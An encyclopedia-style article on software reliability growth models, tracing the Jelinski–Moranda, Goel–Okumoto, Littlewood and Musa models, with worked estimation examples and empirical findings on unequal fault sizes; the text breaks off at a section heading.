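# Software reliability growth models and the accuracy of their predictions

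## What a failure history records and what is predicted from it

A software reliability growth model is a statistical method for predicting how often a program will fail. It takes the record of the program's past failures, assumes that programmers repair the faults behind them, and projects the trend forward. Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first in 1972, and Yim counts more than a hundred in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025). Littlewood (1989), in *Forecasting Software Reliability*, applied several of the best-known models to real failure data and got markedly different forecasts. Because the models disagree, researchers since the early 1980s have scored their forecasts against the failures that came next.

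Growth models estimate reliability. Lyu, in Chapter 1 of the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering* (1996), gives the usual definition of reliability as the probability that software will run without failure for a specified period in a specified environment.

### Faults, failures and inputs

The word "bug" can mean either a failure or a fault. A failure is an event in which the running system does not do what it should. A fault is the defect in the program that causes it. The standard vocabulary, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, places an error between the two. An error is a wrong internal state that may or may not affect the user. A fault that is not producing errors is dormant.

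If a programmer mishandles 29 February in a payroll program, the fault exists as soon as the code is in the program, but no failure happens until someone runs the program for that date. Failures may then happen at every site that runs it until someone fixes the code. A count of faults is therefore a poor guide to the number of failures. In *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation*, a review for Finland's nuclear safety programme, Karanta (2006) quotes an estimate that a commercial program of 350,000 lines can hold more than 2,000 faults, but adds that faults which cause failures are rare.

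Machines fail because parts wear, corrode or burn out, but software has no such parts. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, calls software "pure design", so that every failure goes back to a human mistake. A second identical copy does not protect against failure, since it will fail on the same input.

Probability applies to software failures even though a program that has failed on a particular input will fail on it every time until the fault is removed. Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that this is because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will cause failures or when one of them will next occur. Some failures are nevertheless hard to reproduce because they depend on what other programs the computer was running at the time, which strengthens the case for probability.

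Users make some requests of a program often and others rarely. The program's operational profile lists these requests and the frequency of each. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, treat the program's inputs as random draws from this profile. If the profile changes, the failure rate can change even if the code does not. Littlewood points out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and in 2000 he knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in a different one.

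### Two forms of record

Testers can write down the interval between each failure and the next, or they can count the failures in successive periods. Lyu prints a specimen of each form, and the two specimens describe the same history, of 24 failures in 72 hours:

| Hours of running | Intervals ending in this period (hours) | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.5, 1.2, 2.8, 2.7 | 4 |
| 8–16 | 2.8, 3.0, 1.8, 0.9 | 4 |
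| 16–24 | 1.4, 3.5, 3.4 | 3 |
| 24–32 | 1.2, 0.9, 1.7, 1.4, 2.7 | 5 |
| 32–40 | 3.2, 2.5, 2.0 | 3 |
| 40–48 | 4.5, 3.5 | 2 |
| 48–56 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 56–64 | 7.2 | 1 |
| 64–72 | 10.7 | 1 |

Adding up the intervals between failures gives the information needed to work out the failure counts. Converting counts back to intervals requires guessing, because a count of four failures in eight hours does not show when each failure occurred. Lyu's method is to spread the failures over the period, either evenly or at random.

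Both forms need a measure of exposure, the amount of use during which failures could occur. Calendar time is unsuitable because, as Musa and Ackerman point out, software that never runs never fails. In a system test they report, the second failure came on day 2 and the third on day 9, but only 113 seconds of processor time separated them. Failures 97 and 98 both came on day 73, 1,800 seconds of processor time apart. Measured in calendar time, failures appear to have become more frequent between these two points, although the processor time between failures had grown sixteenfold.

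Processor time is often hard to obtain, and Lyu accepts substitutes such as the number of transactions or test cases. Musa and Ackerman suggest building usage meters into products. They also describe a study of AT&T telephone exchanges, which run day and night, where the number of switching modules in service each day, summed over the days, was an adequate substitute.

The choice of time measure matters for old data as well as new. *Software failure data*, a documentation page for Musa's much-used data sets, lists one system of 21,700 instructions with 136 failures, recorded both as processor time between failures and as failures per working day. The daily counts leave out how long the program ran each day. The processor-time series also includes evidence from a final stretch of running in which nothing failed.

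### Failure rate and the time to the next failure

The failure rate is the number of failures to expect per unit of exposure at a given moment. If the rate has a constant value λ, the time to the next failure follows the exponential distribution, and the chance of getting through an exposure of length x without failure is

R(x) = e^(−λx)

If a program's failure rate λ is 0.01 per hour, it has a 90 per cent chance of running for 10 hours without failing, a 37 per cent chance of running for 100, and a less than 1 per cent chance of running for 500. The mean time to the next failure is 1/λ, or 100 hours, and the program has a 63 per cent chance of failing before then. The median, the point by which it is as likely as not to have failed, is 69 hours (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by λ). The mean is higher than the median because it is raised by a few very long intervals.

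Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, a program with a constant failure rate that has just run for 100 hours without failing is as likely to get through the next 100 as it was to get through the first 100. A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for software that nobody is changing and that people keep using in the same way.

For a system that sits idle until it is needed, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, engineers state the probability of failure per demand, because hours are the wrong unit.

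### Poisson processes and how to fit them

The constant-rate assumption can also be stated in terms of counts. Events form a Poisson process if they arrive at random and the number in one period is independent of the number in any separate period. Musa and Ackerman compare software failures to calls reaching a switchboard, or to taxis breaking down in a city. At 0.01 failures per hour, the expected number in 100 hours is one. The chance of no failures is 37 per cent, of one 37 per cent, of two 18 per cent, and of three or more 8 per cent.

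Repairs should make the failure rate fall, so many growth models use a Poisson process with a changing rate, called a non-homogeneous Poisson process (NHPP). The mean curve of such a process gives the number of failures expected by each point of exposure. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) explains that the curve's rise between two points is the expected number of failures in that stretch, and its slope at any point is the failure rate there. A straight line means a constant rate, and a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens means the program is becoming more reliable. The curve also gives the chance of no failure. If the curve rises by 0.5 over the next 20 hours, the chance that those hours pass without a failure is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent.

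A growth model specifies the general shape of the curve but leaves a few parameters to be estimated, typically the starting failure rate and a number that controls how fast it declines. The usual method is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the values that make the recorded failure history most probable. If the rate is constant, the estimate is the number of failures divided by the time observed. Lyu's example has 24 failures in 72 hours, so the estimated rate is one failure every three hours.

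That describes the specimen poorly. Its last three intervals are its three longest, so a falling failure rate would fit them better.

Maximum likelihood finds the best-fitting curve of the chosen form, even if that form is a poor choice. Beyond the last observation, the prediction depends almost entirely on that curve. Huynh fitted a curve to 14 days of a failure history from IBM. It steepened throughout that period, so the failure rate appeared to be rising. Huynh then extended the same curve to 21 days without adding data, and it began to flatten at about day 14.55, half a day after the observations stopped. Someone reading the longer plot would think the program was about to improve, but the predicted improvement came only from the curve's formula.

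### What "growth" takes for granted

For reliability to grow, each failure must lead someone to find and remove the fault responsible, most of these repairs must help, and the operational profile must stay the same. According to Karanta, most growth models also assume that failures from one fault do not affect the timing of failures from another, and that the software does not change apart from repairs.

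Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Repairs need not be immediate, because analysts can leave repeat failures from a known fault out of the count, as Musa and Ackerman do. Repairs also need not always succeed. According to Littlewood (2000), most growth models either treat repairs as perfect or average out temporary drops in reliability, which he thinks is tolerable where the required reliability is moderate. The latest repair is harder to deal with, because the forecast is for the program after that repair and the earlier history contains no failures of that version. If the repair introduced a new fault, the program may be less reliable than before, and the record would not yet show it. Even if the repair worked, the improvement is uncertain, because nobody knows how often the removed fault would have caused failures.

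The operational profile is easy to get wrong when the failures come from testing. In its recommended practice, the IEEE (2008) repeats the old remark that "software learns to pass its tests" and warns that the resulting estimates depend on how well the tests reproduce how customers use the software. It adds that testers check a program against its specification, so they will miss failures caused by errors in the specification itself.

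Testers may also work a program much harder than customers do. Musa and Ackerman describe how Drake and Wolting, at Hewlett-Packard, compared the failure rate of a computer terminal at the end of testing with its rate in customers' hands. The test rate was 47,805 times the field rate. They applied the same factor to the tests of a second terminal and predicted failures in 1.41 per cent of units a year; the observed figure was 1.58 per cent. This is a single pair of products from one company, and the field rates were estimated from the dates on which units received revised software. Without a first product to calibrate against, the test data would have been useless for predicting field failures.

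The condition that the software stays the same apart from repairs has become harder to meet. Yim studied seven years of outages in machine-learning services with billions of users. Developers may update such software daily or weekly, and each update can remove old faults and introduce new ones, so there is no fixed stock of faults for repairs to use up. The monthly number of outages was much lower after the first 40 months, but it rose, fell and levelled off at different times, and simple one-parameter curves did not fit. Because Yim counted outages by month, the counts reflect any change in how heavily people used the services as well as changes in the failure rate. Many outages also had operational causes, such as a botched release, that repairing faults in the code would not fix.

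### Who wants the predictions

To decide when to stop testing, managers can ask how much more testing a program needs to reach a target failure rate, or how reliable it will be if testing ends on a fixed date. Musa and Ackerman reproduce software output that answers the first question for a project with 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time. The estimated failure rate had fallen from about 13 failures per processor hour to 0.85. The best estimate was that the project would reach its target after five more failures and about five more processor hours, or a little over three days of the project's time. The upper 95 per cent limits were 14 failures and 10.2 processor hours. Those limits allow for chance in the data, but they were calculated on the assumption that the growth model was correct, and a different model could have given a different answer.

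Some assessors who decide whether a system is fit for service, for instance in a nuclear plant, want its operating history to count as evidence. Karanta regards the operational record, meaning when and how the software failed in use, as the best measure of reliability. He ranks test records lower because in most projects programmers are still adding features during testing.

An assessor can use steady-state estimation instead of a trend. This method relies only on the behaviour of the finished version and requires fewer assumptions (Littlewood, 2000). However, many projects leave little time to test the finished version, and a growth model can also use data from debugging. An advisory annex to the international safety standard IEC 61508 applies steady-state estimation to software that already exists. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the annex tabulates how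 many demands or hours such software must have completed without failure. For safety-critical systems, Littlewood suggests being similarly cautious after any repair by treating the program as new and counting only the failure-free running since then.

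## 1972 to 1979: models that count the faults left in a program

The earliest growth models assume that a program starts with a fixed number of faults and that its failure rate depends on how many are left. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) reports that G. R. Hudson of the System Development Corporation described program errors in similar terms in 1967, but only in an internal memo. Zygmund Jelinski and Paul Moranda of McDonnell Douglas Astronautics published their model in 1972. *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983) reports that they built it for the US Navy's tactical data system and parts of the Apollo software. Some contractors saw no need for such work. Norman Schneidewind, who began similar work for the Navy in 1971, told Cusick that contractors kept answering "our software does not fail".

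Martin Shooman published his own model at about the same time. Farr shows that it gives the same failure rate as Jelinski and Moranda's model when the constants are matched.

### The Jelinski–Moranda assumptions

The model assumes that a program contains N faults when testing starts and that each adds the same amount, φ, to the failure rate. It assumes that programmers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure and introduce no new ones. It also assumes that faults cause failures independently of each other and that testers use the program much as its users will.

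Nothing changes between one failure and the next, so the failure rate is constant over that interval and the interval follows the exponential distribution. The rate is φN before the first failure and φ(N − 1) after the first repair. In general,

failure rate before failure i = φ(N − i + 1)

A program with 12 faults and a φ of 0.01 per hour starts with a failure rate of 0.12 per hour, or one failure in about eight hours. With one fault left, it fails once in 100 hours on average. The rate falls by the same amount with each repair and reaches zero when the last fault is removed.

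### Estimating N and φ

Suppose testers have recorded n intervals, t₁ to tₙ. The probability density of each interval is its failure rate multiplied by e^(−rate × tᵢ), and the likelihood is the product of all n densities. Its logarithm is

log L = n log φ + Σ log(N − i + 1) − φ Σ (N − i + 1)tᵢ

where each sum runs from i = 1 to n. At the maximum, a small change in either parameter makes no difference to log L. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

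φ = n / Σ (N − i + 1)tᵢ

Σ 1/(N − i + 1) = φ Σ tᵢ

The sum in the first equation counts each hour once for every fault still in the program, so φ is the number of failures per fault-hour. Substituting it into the second equation leaves only N to find:

Σ 1/(N − i + 1) = n / (N − r), where r = Σ (i − 1)tᵢ / Σ tᵢ

The quantity r is the number of faults already removed, averaged over all the hours of testing. The intervals affect the estimate of N only through r. A computer can find this estimate by trial and error.

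Take an invented history of ten intervals: 7, 11, 8, 10, 15, 22, 20, 25, 28 and 35 hours. They add up to 181 hours, and r is 5.86. The solution is an N of about 11.6 and a φ of about 0.0096 per hour. (N should be a whole number, but it is easier to solve the equation without that restriction.) The fitted model gives these mean intervals:

| Failure | Interval recorded (hours) | Mean interval in the fitted model (hours) |
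|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 6 | 22 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 19 |
| 8 | 25 | 23 |
| 9 | 28 | 29 |
| 10 | 35 | 40 |
| 11 | not yet known | 65 |

The model fits the ten recorded intervals closely. It predicts that the eleventh will be nearly twice as long as the longest so far because, by its estimate, the tenth repair removed one of 2.6 remaining faults and left only 1.6.

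If the last interval had been 15 hours instead of 35, with the other nine unchanged, the estimate of N would rise to about 13.7 and the predicted mean would fall from 65 hours to 36. If it had been 100 hours, the best estimate of N would be 10, the lowest value possible after ten failures, and the predicted failure rate would be zero. Changing a single interval can therefore change whether the program appears to have several faults left or none, although under the model's assumptions its length is largely a matter of chance.

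### Infinite faults, or none left

The estimate of N can also be infinite. Littlewood and Verrall proved in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability* (1981) that it is finite only if

r > (n − 1)/2

The right-hand side is the value r would take if all the intervals were equal. The condition therefore requires the intervals to get longer on the whole, so that a straight line fitted to them slopes upwards. If they do not, the data are best described by a failure rate that stays the same after repairs. The model can match that only with infinitely many faults, each contributing almost nothing to the failure rate.

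After the first four intervals of the invented history, the estimate of N is about 16.5. If the fourth interval had been 8 hours instead of 10, the estimate would have been infinite.

This can happen even when every assumption of the model is true. In *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, Spreij (1985) worked out the probability distribution of r and found that for a large program early in testing, about half of all estimates will be infinite. He then applied the model to 40 failures from a project at the Dutch aerospace laboratory. After 14 failures the estimate was 16 faults in total, with an upper 95 per cent limit of 60. The estimate rose to 111 after 20 failures and was 47 after all 40.

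Estimates that are too low may be more dangerous, because they suggest that testing can stop. In *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, Littlewood and Sofer give the example of System 3, a Bell Laboratories program. After its 25th failure the estimate of N was 25, implying that no faults remained. The program then failed again, and the estimate rose to 26. After every later failure, up to the 38th and last on record, the estimate again equalled the number of failures so far. Littlewood and Sofer report that the model's predictions were too optimistic on almost every data set they analysed.

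Forman and Singpurwalla had already looked for a way to tell when a low estimate can be trusted. Their method, in *An Empirical Stopping Rule for Debugging and Testing Computer Software* (1977), applies when the estimate of N is close to the number of faults found. In Farr's account, the analyst calculates how likely the data would be under other values of N, relative to the best one. With plenty of information, these relative likelihoods should follow a bell-shaped curve around the best value. The analyst accepts the estimate if they do, and otherwise continues testing until the next failure and repeats the check.

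Forman and Singpurwalla also proposed testing directly for remaining faults by running the program for an additional period to see if it fails. A single remaining fault has a probability of 1 − e^(−φt) of causing a failure within t hours. With the φ from the invented history, the program would have to run for about 311 hours to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault, well over the 181 hours of testing so far. The calculation also relies on φ, which was estimated in the same fit as the doubtful N. If the remaining fault is harder to trigger than the ones already found, 311 hours is too short.

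Their work implied that estimates of N are reliable only near the end of debugging. Littlewood and Sofer replied that nobody knows when debugging is near its end, and that the results for System 3 were worst at the end of its record.

### Musa's processor time and his data

Lyu (2002) writes in *Software Reliability Theory* that all growth models used calendar time until 1975. Researchers kept finding that different projects needed different formulas, and John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, suspected that the measure of time was the cause. In *A theory of software reliability and its application*, Musa (1975) measured the intervals between failures in processor time instead. He told Cusick that he had borrowed ideas from Shooman and from Jelinski and Moranda. Lyu considers Musa's model either identical to theirs or a very close approximation, and says that using processor time simplified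 modelling and improved predictions.

Managers still needed dates, so Musa added a second part that converts processor hours into working days, based on the staff and computers available to the project. He told Cusick that before this, the state of the art was "basically guessing when the software would be ready". As far as he knew, he was the first to use a growth model to manage an industrial project while it was under way.

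Musa also added two correction factors, which he describes in *Software Reliability Modeling*. The fault reduction factor is the net number of faults removed per failure, which allows for bad repairs. The test compression factor is the amount of ordinary use that an hour of testing represents. Musa admits that the only practical way to find the compression factor is to take it from a similar project tested in a similar way. He rates the method good for estimating present reliability and fair for future reliability.

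The same paper prints the output for a system with 136 test failures. The best estimate of the mean time to the next failure was 20.4 processor hours, against a target of 27.8. The 95 per cent limits ran from about 7 hours to 999,999. The upper limit is so high because the data were also compatible with no failures after the 136th, so measuring processor time had not solved the problem of estimating how many faults were left.

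Musa's failure data have probably had more influence than his model. He collected them from Bell Laboratories projects in the early 1970s and published them in 1979. The documentation page *Software failure data* lists 16 of the systems, which range from 5,700 instructions to more than 2.4 million, with 36 to 831 failures each. Littlewood and Sofer call Musa's data sets the only readily available ones of reasonable quality. They blame the shortage on companies' fear that publishing failure data would damage confidence in their products. Even in Musa's data, they found only a few programs that passed simple tests for reliability growth. On System 5, the Jelinski–Moranda estimate of N stayed infinite for the first 150 failures.

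Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024) finds that nearly all the data behind growth models still come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s. Jones could not find Musa's original report online, although other authors had reprinted some of its data (*Musa's report "Software Reliability Data"*, 2024).

### Goel and Okumoto's smooth curve

Goel and Okumoto (1979) replaced the staircase of falling rates with a Poisson process whose rate declines smoothly. The expected number of failures by time t is

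m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the number of failures expected if testing went on for ever. The failure rate is the slope of this curve, abe^(−bt).

The formula follows from the Jelinski–Moranda assumptions, except that Goel and Okumoto treat the starting number of faults as random, with a Poisson distribution of mean a, instead of fixed. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, a given fault has a probability of 1 − e^(−φt) of being found by time t, so the expected number found is N(1 − e^(−φt)). This is the same curve as Goel and Okumoto's, with N for a and φ for b.

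One consequence is that, if a and b are known, the number of faults found does not affect the number expected to remain after time T, which is ae^(−bT). *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models* (Abdel-Ghaly, 1986) gives Langberg and Singpurwalla's derivation. The failure rate in the Goel–Okumoto model declines with time even if nothing fails, whereas in the Jelinski–Moranda model it drops by a step at each failure.

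Lyu calls the two models indistinguishable for all practical purposes. Their curves are, but their predictions can differ because the parameters have to be estimated. Fitted by maximum likelihood to the ten invented intervals, the Goel–Okumoto model gives values of about 15.4 for a and about 0.0058 per hour for b. It estimates that 5.4 faults remain, compared with 1.6 in the Jelinski–Moranda fit, and predicts a median time to the next failure of 24 hours instead of 45. With only ten failures, treating the number of faults as random instead of fixed nearly halves the predicted time.

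### Repair, independence and realistic testing

Farr doubts that any project makes every repair perfectly. Musa's fault reduction factor accounts for bad repairs, but only on average. If one repair in ten fails, the factor slows the predicted improvement without identifying which repair failed.

A fixed N also requires a finished program. Jelinski and Moranda later extended their model to programs still under construction by multiplying the failure rate by the fraction of the code already written. Farr objects that managers seldom know how large the finished program will be, and that the extension wrongly assumes the code stops growing between failures.

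The evidence on independence is mixed. In *Validity of Execution-Time Theory of Software Reliability* (1979), Musa checked most of his assumptions against real projects. According to Lyu, Musa's study of 15 projects found no significant correlation between failures. But Littlewood and Sofer saw some evidence of correlation between successive intervals in Musa's published data. They suggest that runs of very short intervals could be a sign of poor repairs. One fault may also hide another by stopping the program before it reaches the second. Lyu thinks this is uncommon once testers are running the whole system, and ignores it.

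No calculation on test data can show that the testing resembled actual use. If it didn't, forecasts of the next failure in the same tests may still be accurate, and those are enough for deciding whether to continue testing. But forecasts of the failures customers will see can be badly wrong, as happened with the Hewlett-Packard terminals.

### Littlewood and Sofer's repair, and the trouble with equal faults

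Littlewood and Sofer thought that much of the Jelinski–Moranda model's poor record came from the way people estimated its parameters. In the model, the failure rate falls in a straight line with each repair and reaches zero after N repairs, where N is the number of faults the program started with. The data come from the early repairs, so they determine the initial failure rate fairly well, but a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate of N.

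They therefore replaced N with the starting failure rate, λ. The rate before failure i becomes λ − (i − 1)φ, and λ need not be a whole multiple of φ. They also used a Bayesian method instead of choosing a single best pair of values. They started by treating all positive values of λ and φ as equally likely, then revised the probability of each pair using the data. The prediction is an average over all the pairs, giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

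Averaging prevents the method from classing a program as fault-free merely because the best single estimate is that no faults remain. On the ten invented intervals, it gives a 15 per cent chance that no faults remain and a median of about 40 hours to the next failure. On System 3, where the original model repeatedly estimated that no faults remained, the method gave probabilities of 20 to 62 per cent for that outcome.

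The new version predicted better on every data set Littlewood and Sofer tried, and they advise using it instead of the original. But it was still too optimistic. On System 40, it gave a 94 per cent chance that the program was free of faults after the 80th failure, and 21 more failures followed. Littlewood and Sofer had doubts about this record because it seemed to show a sudden improvement halfway through. But the predictions for the other systems were also too optimistic, and they concluded that the cause was an assumption both versions share, that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate.

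Lyu partly defends that assumption. He argues that it can hold even when users make some kinds of request more often than others, since a fault that many rare inputs trigger can cause as many failures as one that a few common inputs trigger. He also shows mathematically that the exponential curve is a first approximation for any program with a finite number of faults, even if their rates differ. The approximation gets worse as the rates become more unequal.

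The optimism would be explained if some faults cause failures more often than others. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the first repairs reduce the failure rate most and later ones reduce it less and less. A plot of the failure rate against the number of repairs would therefore drop steeply and then flatten. A straight line fitted to the early part of that curve later falls below it and reaches zero too soon.

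Littlewood and Sofer found a sign of this in the fitted values. A program's starting failure rate does not change, so its estimate should settle down as data accumulate. On System 3 the estimate fell from about 0.0072 failures per second after ten failures to 0.0025 after 38, and it also fell on all the other Musa data sets they analysed. The estimate falls in this way when a straight line is fitted to longer and longer stretches of a flattening curve. Experiments at Boeing by Nagel and Skrivan also suggested that faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures.

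## 1973 to 1984: models in which faults differ in size

In the Jelinski–Moranda model, every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Littlewood and Verrall objected in 1973 that nobody knows beforehand how much a repair will help, and they made the effect of each repair random. In 1981 Littlewood published a model in which faults differ in size, meaning the rate at which they cause failures. As a result, repairs help less as debugging goes on.

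### Littlewood and Verrall's random repairs

Littlewood and Verrall's model does not count faults. It starts from λᵢ, the failure rate during the interval that ends with failure i. If anyone knew this rate, the chance of getting through t hours would be e^(−λᵢt). Because nobody does, the model gives λᵢ a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. Its density is proportional to

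λ^(α−1) e^(−ψ(i)λ)

The shape parameter α is constant, while ψ(i) changes from one failure to the next. The mean rate is α/ψ(i), so reliability grows if ψ(i) rises with i. Abdel-Ghaly uses a straight line, ψ(i) = β₁ + β₂i, and estimates α, β₁ and β₂ by maximum likelihood.

A prediction averages e^(−λt) over all the possible rates. Multiplying the gamma density by e^(−λt) gives another gamma curve, with ψ(i) + t in place of ψ(i), and the area under it is

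chance of no failure in t hours = (ψ(i) / (ψ(i) + t))^α

This is a Pareto distribution, which has a much longer tail than the exponential. With α = 2 and ψ(i) = 100 hours, the mean time to the next failure is 100 hours, the same as for a constant failure rate of 0.01 per hour. But the median is 41 hours instead of 69, and the chance of lasting 1,000 hours is 1 in 121 instead of 1 in 22,000. The program may have a high rate and fail soon, or a low rate and run for a very long time.

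The mean interval is ψ(i)/(α − 1), which is finite only if α is greater than 1. With α = 1 and ψ(i) = 100, the median is 100 hours but the mean is infinite, because a few enormous intervals dominate the average. Predictions then have to use the median or the probability of running for a stated number of hours without a failure.

The estimated failure rate also falls while the program runs without failing, because a program that has run for a long time without failure probably has a low rate. After t failure-free hours the estimate is α/(ψ(i) + t). In the example it starts at 0.02 per hour and halves after 100 hours. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, the rate cannot change until the next repair.

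A repair can also make the program less reliable. If a repair raises ψ from 100 to 110, the mean interval between failures grows by a tenth, but the new failure rate still has a 46 per cent chance of being higher than the old one. If reliability is getting worse overall, the fitted ψ(i) falls as i increases, and the model predicts shorter intervals. Fitting the Jelinski–Moranda model to the same failure history would give an infinite estimate of the number of faults.

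The model's weakness is that successive failure rates are independent. Two programs with the same α and ψ have the same distribution for the failure rate after the next repair, even if one had been failing every ten hours and the other every thousand. A real repair leaves most of the program unchanged, so the new rate should usually be close to the old one. The straight line for ψ(i) is also just a convenient choice, not based on any theory of debugging.

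### Why later repairs gain less

Littlewood's 1981 model goes back to a program with N faults and perfect repairs, but each fault has its own rate. The rates come from a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, so the average fault starts with a rate of α/β. Since the larger faults tend to show themselves early, a fault that has caused no failure in τ hours is probably a small one. By Bayes' theorem its rate has a gamma distribution with parameters α and β + τ, and an average of α/(β + τ). If k faults remain,

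failure rate after τ hours = kα / (β + τ)

The rate drops at each repair because k falls by one, and it also declines between failures because τ is growing.

The 12 faults in the program from the previous section have an average rate of 0.01 per hour. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, every fault has exactly that rate. In Littlewood's model, setting α to 0.5 and β to 50 hours gives the same average but very unequal rates. The table shows how long testers would need to find a given number of faults, based on expected numbers, and the program's failure rate at that point.

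| Faults found | Equal faults: hours of testing | Equal faults: failures per hour | Unequal faults: hours of testing | Unequal faults: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 69 | 0.06 | 150 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 139 | 0.03 | 750 | 0.0019 |
| 11 | 248 | 0.01 | 7,150 | 0.00007 |

Removing the first six of the twelve faults cuts the failure rate by seven-eighths in the program with unequal faults, compared with half in the program with equal faults. The first program then fails every 67 hours on average and the second every 17. The six unequal faults that remain hardly matter to most users, but finding them takes far longer.

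### Curves that never level off

Other models drop the fixed stock of faults. In 1964 Duane noticed that the cumulative number of failures in several kinds of hardware followed a power of the operating time, and Crow later turned this observation into a Poisson process with a changing rate. The expected number of failures by time t is

m(t) = kt^b

Reliability grows if b is less than 1, stays constant if b equals 1 and declines if b is greater than 1. With b = 0.5 and ten failures in the first 100 hours, the curve reaches 20 failures at 400 hours and 100 at 10,000. At this value of b, total testing time must always quadruple to halve the failure rate. When b is below 1, the formula gives an infinite failure rate at the start of testing. Abdel-Ghaly regards this as a minor fault in a curve meant for finite stretches of testing.

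Musa and Okumoto proposed a logarithmic curve in 1984. They assumed that the failure rate falls by a fixed proportion with each expected failure, so that after m expected failures it is λ₀e^(−θm). The rate is also the slope of the curve of expected failures, and solving for that curve gives

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θt + 1)

A program with a starting failure rate λ₀ of 0.12 per hour and a θ of 0.1 loses about a tenth of its current failure rate with each failure. It should fail 8 times in the first 100 hours, 26 times by 1,000 hours and 48 times by 10,000. Early repairs reduce the rate by more than later ones, as in Littlewood's model, because the rate is higher when they are made.

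When a program's reliability is growing, the expected total number of failures is finite in the Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto and Littlewood models and unlimited in the Duane and Musa–Okumoto models. Although no program contains infinitely many faults, one with thousands of rare faults will not run out of them during any period that matters, and bad repairs may add more. Models with an unlimited total also cannot produce the Jelinski–Moranda model's worst error, an estimate that no faults remain. However, they give managers no estimate of how many faults are left.

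### Debugging the same program fifty times

An ordinary project debugs each program once, so it records at most one first failure for each fault, which is too little data to measure how often that fault causes failures. Phyllis Nagel and James Skrivan of Boeing, working for NASA, got more data by debugging the same program repeatedly. Two programmers each wrote programs to three specifications. A computer then ran each program on random inputs and compared the output with that of an older program that had been in use for some time. At each failure, the experimenters recorded which fault was responsible and how many executions had passed since the last failure, then corrected the fault and continued. When they reached a stopping point, they restored the original program with its faults and began again with new inputs. They did this 50 times in the standard design.

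Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, concluded that the faults' rates varied so widely that the finding "invalidates many of the popular software reliability models now in use". A second round brought in three more programmers and a fourth problem, and Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, give the rate of every fault found. These are the figures for one missile-tracking program:

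| Fault, most frequent first | Runs in which it appeared, out of 50 | Failures per execution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.0005 |
| 6 | 49 | 0.00035 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.000006 |

The rate of the last fault is estimated from a single failure, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. Without that fault, the largest is still about 1,300 times the size of the smallest.

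The experimenters also estimated each program's failure rate after every repair. Each repair removed a roughly constant proportion of the rate, so the estimates lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In one satellite-geometry program, the rate fell from 0.70 failures per execution to 0.0003 over seven repairs, or by about two-thirds per repair on average, though individual repairs cut it by between 38 and 90 per cent. This pattern is much closer to Musa and Okumoto's assumption than to the assumption of equal faults, under which the rate would have followed a straight line on an ordinary scale.

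A repeat of the experiment on two of the first programs used a mix of inputs with more locations near the equator. One fault's rate fell from 0.081 to 0.013 per execution, and another's rose from 0.0002 to 0.0011. A fault's size therefore depends on the operational profile as well as the code.

Some results also fit the new models poorly. Nagel and colleagues found that the lengths of adjacent intervals were usually positively correlated, in a few cases above 0.5, although Littlewood and Verrall's model treats them as independent. The longest intervals were also somewhat shorter than the best-fitting exponential distribution would produce, though a mixture of different rates should make them longer. But 50 runs contain few very long intervals, so this is weak evidence against a long tail.

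Each program was small and written by one person. On a fourth problem, a clustering routine, two programmers each made only one fault that testing could find. But *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking programs, replicated the main result, again finding unequal faults and an approximately log-linear decline. Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) notes that such replication is rare in software engineering. Few researchers followed up the work. Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* attributes the lack of follow-up to the work's publication as a NASA report by people outside universities, who did little to promote it.

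### Adams's 5,000-year faults

Edward Adams of IBM found the same inequality in commercial software. He analysed years of failure reports from customers using nine large systems and published the results in 1984. In each system, about a third of the known faults had a mean time to failure of more than 5,000 years for a single user. Nobody could observe such a fault without thousands of customers. Across 10,000 installations running continuously, a 5,000-year fault causes about two failures a year.

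Removing 100 faults of that size would prevent at most one failure per customer every 50 years. Adams asked whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet affected them. He concluded that most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of faults that cause frequent failures, which show up early in a product's life. Fixes can also contain faults, so he thought it better for the typical user of code already used for some hundreds of months to wait for a failure and then repair its cause.

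Adams estimated the long mean times from a fitted distribution of rates, so the exact share of faults with mean times beyond 5,000 years depends on that fit. His data have an advantage over the NASA experiments because they come from large programs used by real users.

### Miller's single family

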